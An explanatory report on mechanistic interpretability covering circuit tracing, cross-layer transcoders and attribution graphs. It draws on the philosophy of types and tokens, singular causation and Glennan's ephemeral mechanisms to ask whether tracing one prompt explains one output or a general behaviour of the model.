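# Token and type mechanisms: what tracing a single prompt explains about a neural network

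## Explaining one output and explaining a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how it is likely to continue. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs, by identifying the parts inside them and working out what the parts do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examine one such output in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model supplied "Austin". Inside the network, they found activity that represented Dallas, then activity that represented Texas, which combined with activity for the idea of a capital to produce the answer.

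A *prompt* is the text that a model receives, and a *trace* is any account of the computation on a single prompt, whatever method produced it. A trace of the Dallas sentence would explain why the model answered "Austin" there. It would help explain how the model answers similar questions, about Houston or Chicago for example, only if the network processes those prompts in much the same way. Both the single answer and the general behaviour come up in the summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduces the method behind the Dallas result. The aim is to uncover "mechanisms underlying behaviors of language models", and the method produces diagrams of the computation on chosen prompts.

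Historians and natural scientists also explain both single events and recurring ones. In *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, the philosopher Stuart Glennan (2009) calls an explanation historical when it describes how one particular event came about, and he includes accounts of extinctions and of the formation of the solar system. An ahistorical explanation covers many instances of something that recurs, such as how stars generate energy or how meiosis works. The stock market crash of 2008 can be explained in both ways. A historian can follow the decisions of that autumn, including the decision not to bail out Lehman Brothers, or can present the crash as one more speculative bubble, like those that have recurred since speculators drove up shares in the French Mississippi Company in the 1720s. An investor can learn something about the next crash from the bubble account, but only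 the account of the decisions explains why this crash hit those particular firms that autumn.

### Types and tokens

Philosophers describe this difference with two terms that the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce introduced in 1906. A *type* is a kind of thing, and a *token* is one particular instance of it. Liebesman (2026), in *Types and Tokens*, imagines a note to his daughter that consists of the word "remember" followed by the word "homework" three times. The note contains four word tokens but only two word types. Peirce's tokens include one-time events as well as objects, so the model's answer "Austin" at a certain moment is a token of the type "naming state capitals".

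A token belongs to many types at once. The "Austin" answer is an instance of naming a capital, answering a question about Texas, drawing a conclusion in two steps and finishing a sentence with a proper noun. Anyone who asks how the model produces answers of this type has to specify which type they mean, because the explanation can differ between types.

In language modelling, "token" also means the unit of text that a model reads and outputs, which is a word or a piece of one. Throughout this report, *text token* means this unit, and "token" alone has Peirce's sense. A text token that occurs three times in a prompt is, in Peirce's terms, one type with three tokens.

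### Singular and general causal claims

Claims about causes divide in the same way. In Glennan's *Singular and General Causal Relations* (2011), a *singular causal claim* states that one particular event caused another: the heat a cook applied to the butter yesterday evening caused it to melt. A *general causal claim* states that one kind of event causes another: heating butter causes it to melt. Philosophers also speak of token and type causation, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), whose examples are "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes".

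With butter both claims are true, but in other cases the singular claim seems to be true while the general one is false. In an example from Michael Scriven, somebody reaches for a packet of cigarettes, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, yet reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause carpet stains. In another, which Patrick Suppes credits to Deborah Rosen, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the ball to go in, although hitting trees is usually a poor way to get a ball into a hole.

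A general causal claim can also be true when no particular case of it has occurred. Ellery Eells pointed out that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. Glennan discusses a similar example from Christopher Hitchcock, that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death. This would be false if it meant that everybody, or somebody, has died from eating the uranium, since nobody has eaten any. Glennan proposes a conditional reading: for any person, if that person were to eat a kilogram of uranium-235, eating it would cause that person's death. On this reading, a general claim covers cases that have not occurred. General claims can also be true despite exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it, and drowsy driving can cause crashes although most drowsy drivers do not crash.

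For a language model, "activity for Texas caused the answer 'Austin' on this prompt about Dallas" is a singular claim. "Activity for a state causes the model to name that state's capital" is a general claim, which also covers prompts nobody has tried. If the model uses the state to find the capital for Dallas but relies on a direct association between city and capital for nearly every other city, only the singular claim is true. If the model usually uses the state but completes the Dallas sentence by rote because it was so common in the training text, only the general claim is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a singular claim still needs some regularity behind it, perhaps one that nobody has yet described.

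### What the new mechanists mean by a mechanism

Interpretability researchers look for what they call mechanisms. The philosophers who have written most about that term are the new mechanists, a group that formed in the late twentieth century, largely around the universities of Chicago and Pittsburgh. They objected to the doctrine that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature, pointing out that biologists seldom do that and more often describe how a thing works. Many definitions of a mechanism followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal one that most of the group can accept: a mechanism is a set of parts that act and interact, organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon.

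The synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell signals to another, is a standard example of a mechanism. The phenomenon is the passing of a signal between cells. The parts include the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules that the sending cell releases, and the receptors on the receiving cell. They interact when the molecules bind to matching receptors, which changes the electrical state of the receiving cell. Organisation distinguishes the mechanism from a mere collection of the same parts, since the release has to come before the binding and the receptors have to be where the molecules arrive.

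On this account, a mechanism includes only parts that contribute to the phenomenon being explained, so its boundary depends on the phenomenon. An engine's intake valve belongs to one mechanism in an explanation of how the engine runs, and to another in an explanation of how it makes its noise. For the Dallas prompt, the phenomenon could be the single answer "Austin" or the model's capacity to name the capital of the state a city is in. The definition leaves open whether one mechanism is responsible for both.

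A *token mechanism* consists of the particular parts and interactions that produced one event on one occasion. A *type mechanism* is a kind of organised arrangement of parts that produces a behaviour on many occasions. The new mechanists' usual examples are types. Glennan's reason is that a neuroscientist who studies the synapse wants to know how neurons signal in general, and countless neurons fire countless times. His other examples are washing machines, eyes and the geyser Old Faithful. Each is a *mechanistic system*, a stable arrangement that works in the same way again and again, though it can fail, as when a washer breaks or an eye goes blind.

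Some definitions require mechanisms to be regular. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote in 2000 that a mechanism must be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to termination conditions". The minimal definition drops this requirement to admit mechanisms that work only once, which Glennan calls ephemeral. But Krickel observes in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* that many authors still assume, at least tacitly, that mechanisms must be regular in type-level explanations.

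An account of a type mechanism can also explain a single event. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that a scientist's model of a mechanism explains a capacity directly, and may explain a particular event once one adds a statement of the initial conditions. Someone who knows how synapses work and learns that a neuron received a certain signal can explain why it fired. Researchers who trace a prompt instead start from an event and want to explain the capacity, so they need some reason to count the mechanism behind the event as one of a type.

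How to sort mechanisms into types is partly a matter of choice. Glennan and Phyllis Illari, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, hold that one can classify mechanisms by their phenomena, by their parts and activities, or by their organisation, and that these classifications are equally objective. Two mechanisms for the same phenomenon may therefore be of the same type under one classification and of different types under another. Once someone chooses a classification, though, whether two mechanisms are of the same type is a matter of fact.

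### A language model as a mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability research seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. They count events as well as behaviours among the phenomena to be explained, so a single answer and a general capacity both qualify. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this kind of explanation to neural networks in more detail, treating neurons, connections and circuits as the parts and the mathematical operations on them as the activities. He concedes that showing that such things count as parts takes more argument, and for his own purposes he assumes that they are abstractions from components of the physical hardware.

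To follow a trace one needs a little of the engineers' vocabulary. A language model splits its prompt into text tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms step by step. *Attention* layers move information from one position in the text to another, so that what the network computes at the end of the sentence can draw on the word "Dallas" earlier in it. *MLP layers* (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position by itself, with large banks of simple units, the neurons, each of which responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. After the last layer the network has computed a score for every text token in its vocabulary. That score is the text token's *logit*, and the model turns logits into probabilities by the rule

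*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of text token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A lead of one in logit makes a text token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. To explain the answer "Austin" is thus, in practice, to explain why "Austin" had a higher logit than the alternatives. One run of the computation from prompt to logits is a *forward pass*. It yields a single text token, and for a longer answer the program adds the new text token to the text and runs the network again.

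A forward pass involves two sets of numbers. The *weights* determine what each layer does to its input. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, on large quantities of text, and they then stay fixed. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes afresh from each prompt. The activity for Texas is a pattern of activations, produced by weights that were in place before anyone typed the sentence and that stay the same for the next one.

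The same weights and the same prompt give the same logits, apart from small rounding differences, so researchers can rerun an event inside a network as often as they like. But the same weights can process two prompts quite differently, because a neuron that is active on one may contribute nothing on the other, and the attention layers recompute how much each position draws on the others for each prompt. The trace behind the Dallas result is even more specific to its prompt, since the researchers follow the computation in a local replacement model, a more readable copy of the network that they adjust to match the original on that one prompt.

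There are three views of what a trace explains. The first is that it explains only one output on one prompt, and any wider claim needs separate evidence. The second is that it shows one run of a stable mechanism, the trained network, much as a recording from one synapse shows one run of a mechanism that works the same way in many other synapses. The third is that the mechanism belongs to a family of prompts with similar traces, so a trace explains more than its own prompt but less than the model's overall behaviour.

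## How a model's computation on one prompt is traced

In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes the method behind the Dallas result. Some numbers in the method's diagrams come directly from weights that are the same for every prompt, while others hold only for the prompt being traced. How much a trace can show about other prompts therefore depends partly on how the researchers build it.

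### Features instead of neurons

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them poor units to trace. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a separate component, a *transcoder*, which takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Its units are called *features*. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and having many features active at once, so only a small fraction are active at any point in a text. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital", by looking at the passages that activate it.

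Features connect to the rest of the network through the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers at each position in the text. Every attention and MLP layer takes this stream as input and adds its own result to it. A feature *s* has an *encoder* vector *e*ₛ, which determines how strongly the stream activates it, and one or more *decoder* vectors, which determine what it adds. Its activation is

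*a*ₛ = JumpReLU(*e*ₛ · *x*),

where *x* is the residual stream at the feature's layer, and JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number unchanged above a threshold and otherwise returns zero.

In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, it has a decoder vector for its own layer and another for each later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is then

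*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σₛ *a*ₛ *d*ₛ(ℓ),

where the sum runs over all features at layer ℓ or earlier and *d*ₛ(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which feature *s* contributes to layer ℓ.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per text token, and it predicted the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per text token, and its normalised error was 11.5%.

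### The replacement model

A *replacement model* is the original network with the transcoder's predictions in place of the output of every MLP layer. The attention layers work as before. It can run on any prompt. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next text token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

That figure comes from a deliberately hard test. The researchers took passages from a public collection of text and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match can be much closer on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the study's own tasks. The two percentages come from different models and different kinds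 of prompt, so they are weak evidence of which transcoder is better.

A replacement model loses accuracy partly because errors build up. Each layer's input already contains the errors of earlier layers, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs. A transcoder can also predict MLP outputs well and still make a poor replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with replacements that keep only the network's most active neurons and add a small learned correction. The two kinds left similar shares of the MLP outputs unexplained, but the transcoder models' next-token predictions differed much more from the original model's.

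### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

To study a single output, the researchers need a model that matches the original network more closely. They run the original network on the chosen prompt and record what happens, then build a *local replacement model*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists its ingredients as frozen attention patterns, frozen normalisation and error corrections.

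An attention layer consists of several *heads*. For each position in the text, a head computes an *attention pattern*, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much the head draws from that position and each earlier one. The local replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns instead of computing new ones. It also uses the recorded normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the network divides the stream to keep its values in a workable range. At every layer and position, the researchers add an *error term*, equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. With these changes, all activations and logits exactly match those of the original model on that prompt.

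Attention patterns and normalization denominators normally change with the activations, so one feature's effect depends on all the others. Freezing them makes each feature's input, before its threshold applies, a sum of separate contributions from earlier parts of the model.

The error terms guarantee that the logits match the original model's exactly, however poor the transcoder is. If a transcoder had no active features, the error terms would equal the entire MLP outputs and the logits would still be right, but the trace would explain almost nothing. So we learn little from the match until we know how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms.

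### The attribution graph

The diagram of the local replacement model's computation is an *attribution graph*. It has a node for each text token in the prompt, for each feature active at each position, for each error term, and for the most probable outputs. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the size

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*),

the source's activation times the weight of the connection between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, since they stand for whatever the transcoder failed to predict.

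Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have since replicated the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote the output "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

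A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute size of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to one. If *M* is the table of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

*B* = *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. How much to prune is a matter of judgement. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting leaves 55 nodes, while a looser one leaves 236 and accounts for more of the computation.

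The researchers then group similar features by hand. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital", each in different contexts or capitalisations. The researchers treat them as one unit because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt. This grouping might be poor for a prompt where the meaning of "digital" mattered.

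The *replacement score* is one measure of how much a graph explains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of the influence from the prompt's text tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Later designs have improved the score only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* introduces a method that selects active features from all layers together instead of keeping a fixed number in each layer, which raised the average score over 100 prompts by 0.04.

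On unusual prompts, error nodes can dominate the trace. The Anthropic team gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The five organisations that replicated the work had the same problem in many cases.

### Which part of an edge carries over to other prompts

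The weight *w*(*s*→*t*) adds up all the routes by which the source's output can reach the target without passing through another feature. One route runs straight along the residual stream, and the others pass through attention heads. Grouped this way, the edge is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × (*V*(*s*,*t*) + Σₚ *α*ₚ*u*ₚ).

*V*(*s*,*t*) is the *virtual weight*, the strength of the direct route:

*V*(*s*,*t*) = *e*ₜ · Σ *d*ₛ(ℓ),

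where the sum runs over the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's. Only trained vectors enter this formula, so the virtual weight is the same on every prompt. In the attention part, *p* stands for a route through one or more heads. The number *u*ₚ is the strength that the network's weights give to this route, and *α*ₚ is the product of the attention weights along it on this particular prompt. The frozen normalisation denominators scale the attention routes as well, but the example below leaves them out.

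Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2.0 and connects to the target through a virtual weight of 0.5 and one attention route with a strength of 1.0. On this prompt the head's attention weight is 0.4, so the edge is 2.0 × (0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0) = 1.8. On a second prompt the source has the same activation, but the attention weight is only 0.1, so the edge is 2.0 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0) = 1.2. The virtual weight and the strength of the attention route are fixed across prompts, and only the attention weight has changed. The virtual weight therefore contributes 1.0 to the edge on both prompts, while the attention route's contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In practice the activation would usually differ too, and on a prompt where the source feature is inactive there would be no edge.

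The example assumes that both features are at the same position in the text, because the residual stream does not carry information between positions. Features at different positions interact only through attention, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An edge from a feature at "Dallas" to a feature at the end of the sentence therefore has no virtual-weight term, and its size depends entirely on the attention patterns of that prompt. A researcher thus has the least reason to assume that edges combining information from different words are the same on other prompts.

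A virtual weight may not be very informative by itself, since two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found virtual weights easier to interpret when they restricted them to the features active in two-digit addition.

### Whether the substitute works like the original

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It describes the original model only if the two work in the same way, which an exact match on one prompt does not show. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it near a chosen point. For example, the straight line 2*x* − 1 approximates the curve *x*² near *x* = 1. Both equal 1 at that point, and at *x* = 1.1 they are still close, at 1.20 and 1.21, but at *x* = 3 the line gives 5 and the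 curve 9. The local replacement model's guarantee is weaker than the line's. The line has the same value and slope as the curve at the chosen point, whereas the error terms guarantee only the same value, so the two models may respond differently to even a small change.

The capital-city prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how the mechanisms could differ. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the longer graph the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other, which the shorter graph does not show. If the original network does work this way, the cross-layer version reaches the right answer by a different mechanism.

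*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a laboratory animal that researchers study to learn about another species. Findings about the animal apply to the other species only if the two are alike in the relevant respects, and the same condition applies to a transcoder and the network it stands in for. Matching outputs cannot show that the condition is met, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

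Researchers therefore test a graph by intervening in the original network. In the Dallas case, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote outputs beginning with "DA", as the graph predicted.

Such tests are less strict than they look, partly because the researchers keep the attention patterns frozen. A direct edge between two features is then almost certain to pass, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights from which the researchers calculated the edge. The tests are more informative about indirect effects, where one feature affects a second and the second affects a third. The researchers also usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the greatest effect.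 Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so in many experiments they set them to the negative of their original value or further below zero. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

A more systematic test covered 20 prompts. The researchers switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these effects with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Graph influence is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, so the result does not show whether the graphs correctly show which features raise others and which suppress them.

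They also compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole by making the same change to a feature in both, with attention frozen, and following its effects through the later layers. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). But the normalised error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew with every further layer. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and the difference in size was greater with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the local replacement model's handling of normalisation causes the difference in size. They conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a coarse level but predict effects many layers away much less well. Traces of long chains of steps therefore need more checking than traces of short ones.

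### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature was suppressed. Haiku has features that lead it to say that it cannot answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed, but the graph leaves them out because they are inactive.

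The researchers found this mechanism by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. They needed more than one prompt to explain even a single answer, because without some idea of what to look for, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

### Why the model attends where it does

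Frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap. The graph records what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model answered "Sally" because the name was in the text, not why it picked that word over another. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks for the year the Second World War ended, the model chooses option B. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model knew that B was right. *Circuit Tracing* concedes that the graphs are "essentially useless" in cases like these.

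Kamath and colleagues addressed this gap in July 2025. A head scores each pair of positions, the one it is working on (the *query*) and the one it may draw from (the *key*). The score is

score(*q*, *k*) = *x*_q · *W x*_k,

where *x*_q and *x*_k are the residual streams at the two positions and *W* is a table of numbers that the head's weights determine. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair contributes the product of the two activations and a fixed number that depends on the two feature vectors and *W*. Like a virtual weight, that number comes from the trained network and not from the prompt. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs that contribute most, and also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

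For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads respond to features for names in general and to features for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the calculation of the scores at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. They could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arose, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

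The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Certain heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads appeared to play a similar part when the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23. In discussing the "Aunt Sally" prompt, however, the researchers warn that they name heads after their role on the prompt being studied and expect them to have other roles on other prompts.

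Explaining the scores does not fully explain the attention pattern. The network turns scores into weights with the same kind of rule that turns logits into probabilities, so the weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others. A high score for "Sally" leads to a high weight only if no other word scores much higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the competing scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. To keep the number of routes through attention heads manageable, they also replaced transcoders with sparse components that describe the residual stream at each layer. As a result, the calculated effects through the MLP layers are not linear, unlike in the earlier graphs, and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

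Other groups have tried to make attention itself easier to read. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026) split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components, and trace high scores to features that line up in them. He, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2026) take an approach closer to the transcoder, training a sparse substitute for the attention layers to separate behaviours that the original network spreads over several heads. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines this substitute with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, users can now generate such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B (*Circuit Tracing with Interpretable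 Attention*). The graphs include attention features as separate nodes and list the pairs of features that made each one draw on a particular position.

Retraining the network can also make its computation simpler to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves most of a model's attention weights at zero. Over ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the effects that pass through attention took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. These simpler traces describe only the retrained model, and we would need a separate comparison to show that ordinary GPT-2 produces the same answers in the same way.

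## First view: a trace explains a single event

A local replacement model matches the original network exactly on one prompt, and its frozen attention patterns are specific to that prompt. On the narrowest view, a trace explains only that prompt's output, as a historian's account might explain one death or one lost battle, and any broader claim about the model needs more evidence. The best philosophical support for this view comes from Glennan's work on ephemeral mechanisms. He wrote about human and natural history, so applying his account to traced prompts extends it, and he has not taken a position on that extension.

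### Which parts of a story matter

Historians usually explain an event by telling a story, and philosophers have long disagreed about what connects the events in it. Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that general laws must connect them, but critics replied that history has few such laws or none. In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that we explain an event by locating it in the *causal nexus*, a network of causal processes that cross one another. A rolling billiard ball is a process, and so is a ball at rest, because each keeps a stable structure and can carry a change in its properties through space or time. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other. The nexus reaches back indefinitely, so no explanation can describe all of it, and how much to include depends on its purpose.

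A historical narrative resembles a small piece of this nexus. Glennan pictures it as a tree of events whose branches converge on the event being explained. An attribution graph has much the same form, with paths that start at the prompt's words and converge on an output.

Christopher Hitchcock raised a problem for Salmon's theory in 1995. A billiard player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue gives the cue ball both momentum and a blue chalk mark, but only the momentum helps to explain where the eight ball ends up. Both changes come from the same interaction, so a description of processes and interactions gives no reason to mention one and leave out the other.

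Tracing a prompt raises the same problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every output of a neural network has a "straightforward explanation", which is the network's entire computation on that input. This computation is, in effect, a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but it is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Even a heavily pruned graph can leave Hitchcock's question unanswered. In the acronym graph, for example, a node for "Digital" does not by itself show that only the word's first letter matters.

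Salmon's theory also gives no guidance on how finely to describe an event. In Glennan's example, the KGB catches a spy because a mole in the CIA passed on information, and it makes no difference whether the mole spoke, wrote or handed over a flash drive. Salmon later defined interactions as exchanges of conserved physical quantities. A telephone call to the KGB may well involve such an exchange, but the exchange does not explain the spy's capture.

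Glennan solves both problems with *change-relating generalisations*, which describe how changing a property of one part would change a property of another. If the cue ball had less momentum, the eight ball would roll less far, but if the cue ball were a different colour, the eight ball would roll just as far. The generalisation therefore identifies momentum, not colour, as relevant. It also indicates the grain, because it describes whole objects such as balls or vehicles, not their fragments.

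Hempel's laws were supposed to hold without exception, but these generalisations hold because of a mechanism and fail when it fails. Regiments usually march when generals order them to, for example, but only because a chain of command connects them, and a garbled message or a mutiny can break that chain.

The blog post *Dust in the Wind. The Mechanistic Approach to Explanation in Historiography* finds a gap in this solution. Barometer readings and storms also fit a change-relating generalisation, because if the reading had dropped, a storm would have followed, but the reading does not cause the storm. We therefore need to know what causal relevance is before we can choose the right generalisations, and mechanisms cannot define it.

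This gap causes less trouble in practice when studying a neural network than when studying history. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Researchers can do a similar test on a feature by changing its activation and letting the later layers run. If the feature only accompanies the real cause, the output should not change.

### Glennan's three conditions

Glennan calls a collection of interacting parts an ephemeral mechanism when it meets three conditions:

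1. Direct, invariant, change-relating generalisations describe how the parts interact.
2. The arrangement of the parts may come from chance or from outside factors.
3. The arrangement is short-lived and unstable, and it is not an instance of a multiply realised type, meaning a type with many separate instances.

His example is the death of the French literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980. Barthes was walking home from a lunch with François Mitterrand when a laundry truck hit him as he crossed a Paris street. The parts of the mechanism include Barthes, Mitterrand, the other guests, the traffic lights and the truck.

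The collision itself fits the reliable generalisation that large moving vehicles usually injure the people they hit. The truck injured Barthes because it was solid and had a lot of momentum, and the name of the laundry on its side made no difference. The bumper that hit him doesn't explain his injuries on its own either, since a loose bumper would not have had enough momentum to cause them.

Chance brought Barthes and the truck together. Glennan adds that the mechanism would still be ephemeral if rival critics had plotted with the waiters and the driver, because the second condition allows the arrangement to come from chance but does not require it. The arrangement also lasted only briefly, and Barthes would have lived if the timing had been slightly different. Laundry trucks do not regularly kill French citizens, as guillotines did.

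Chance affects how the parts come together, but a good narrative shows that, once they have, the outcome was likely or necessary. Glennan tests this requirement on the story of a graduate student who takes his own life after his mother dies, his girlfriend leaves him and he fails his exams. These events prompted the suicide, but most people in the same position would not have killed themselves. Glennan accepts that, on his theory, a narrative fails to explain an outcome insofar as it fails to show why the outcome had to happen.

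Whether an event counts as ephemeral also depends on how we describe it. Historians often say that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War, and also that Europe's alliances, arms race and mobilisation plans made the war practically inevitable. Glennan thinks these claims are compatible because they describe the event differently. Described as a particular conflict that began on a particular date, the war had an ephemeral mechanism, because the assassination was a chance event that nobody could repeat. But if we describe the event as the outbreak of a war between the great powers, it was the expected product of a fairly stable system.

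But choosing a grain does not settle every such dispute. Some historians think American industry made an Allied victory in the Second World War nearly certain, while others think the victory depended on lucky episodes such as the Battle of Midway. Both sides describe the same outcome at the same grain, but they disagree about how easily it could have been different.

### What a trace of one prompt explains

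*Circuit Tracing* includes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for which the 18-layer research model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The network computes logits, which determine the probabilities, and a separate step then chooses a text token. If that step always takes the most probable token, the answer is always "basketball". If it samples according to the probabilities, about 35 answers in 100 will be something else, even though the network's computation is the same each time.

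The trace therefore explains the logit of "basketball" and why it is higher than the logits of the alternatives. It does not explain the random draw. If the program draws "football", the trace can show why "football" had the probability it had, but nothing in the network made the program draw it. This fits Glennan's demand for necessity, because the weights and the prompt determine the logits, apart from rounding, but not which word is drawn.

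The graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads through features for sports and for naming a sport, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and leads through basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features, including those for Jordan, also have direct edges to the output.

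*The Roles of Possibility and Mechanism in Narrative Explanation* (2022) identifies two main components of an explanatory narrative: a space of possibilities and a causal mechanism. The Jordan graph provides some of each. The path from "sport" makes a range of sports likely, and the path from "Jordan" puts basketball ahead of the others. Without the first path, the explanation would leave out why the main alternative was football and not, for instance, a city.

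### Do the parts interact in regular ways?

The first condition is the easiest for a trace to meet. In the local replacement model, each connection's weight is a change-relating generalisation about two features. The field's vocabulary assumes something like this. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), the field takes its name from causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn causes into effects according to lawlike regularities. This definition does not require the whole arrangement of features to occur more than once.

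Researchers can test these regularities in the original network. In the Jordan example, suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group of features, as we would expect if the two paths run side by side. Suppressing the basketball features on the second path also had a large effect on the logit.
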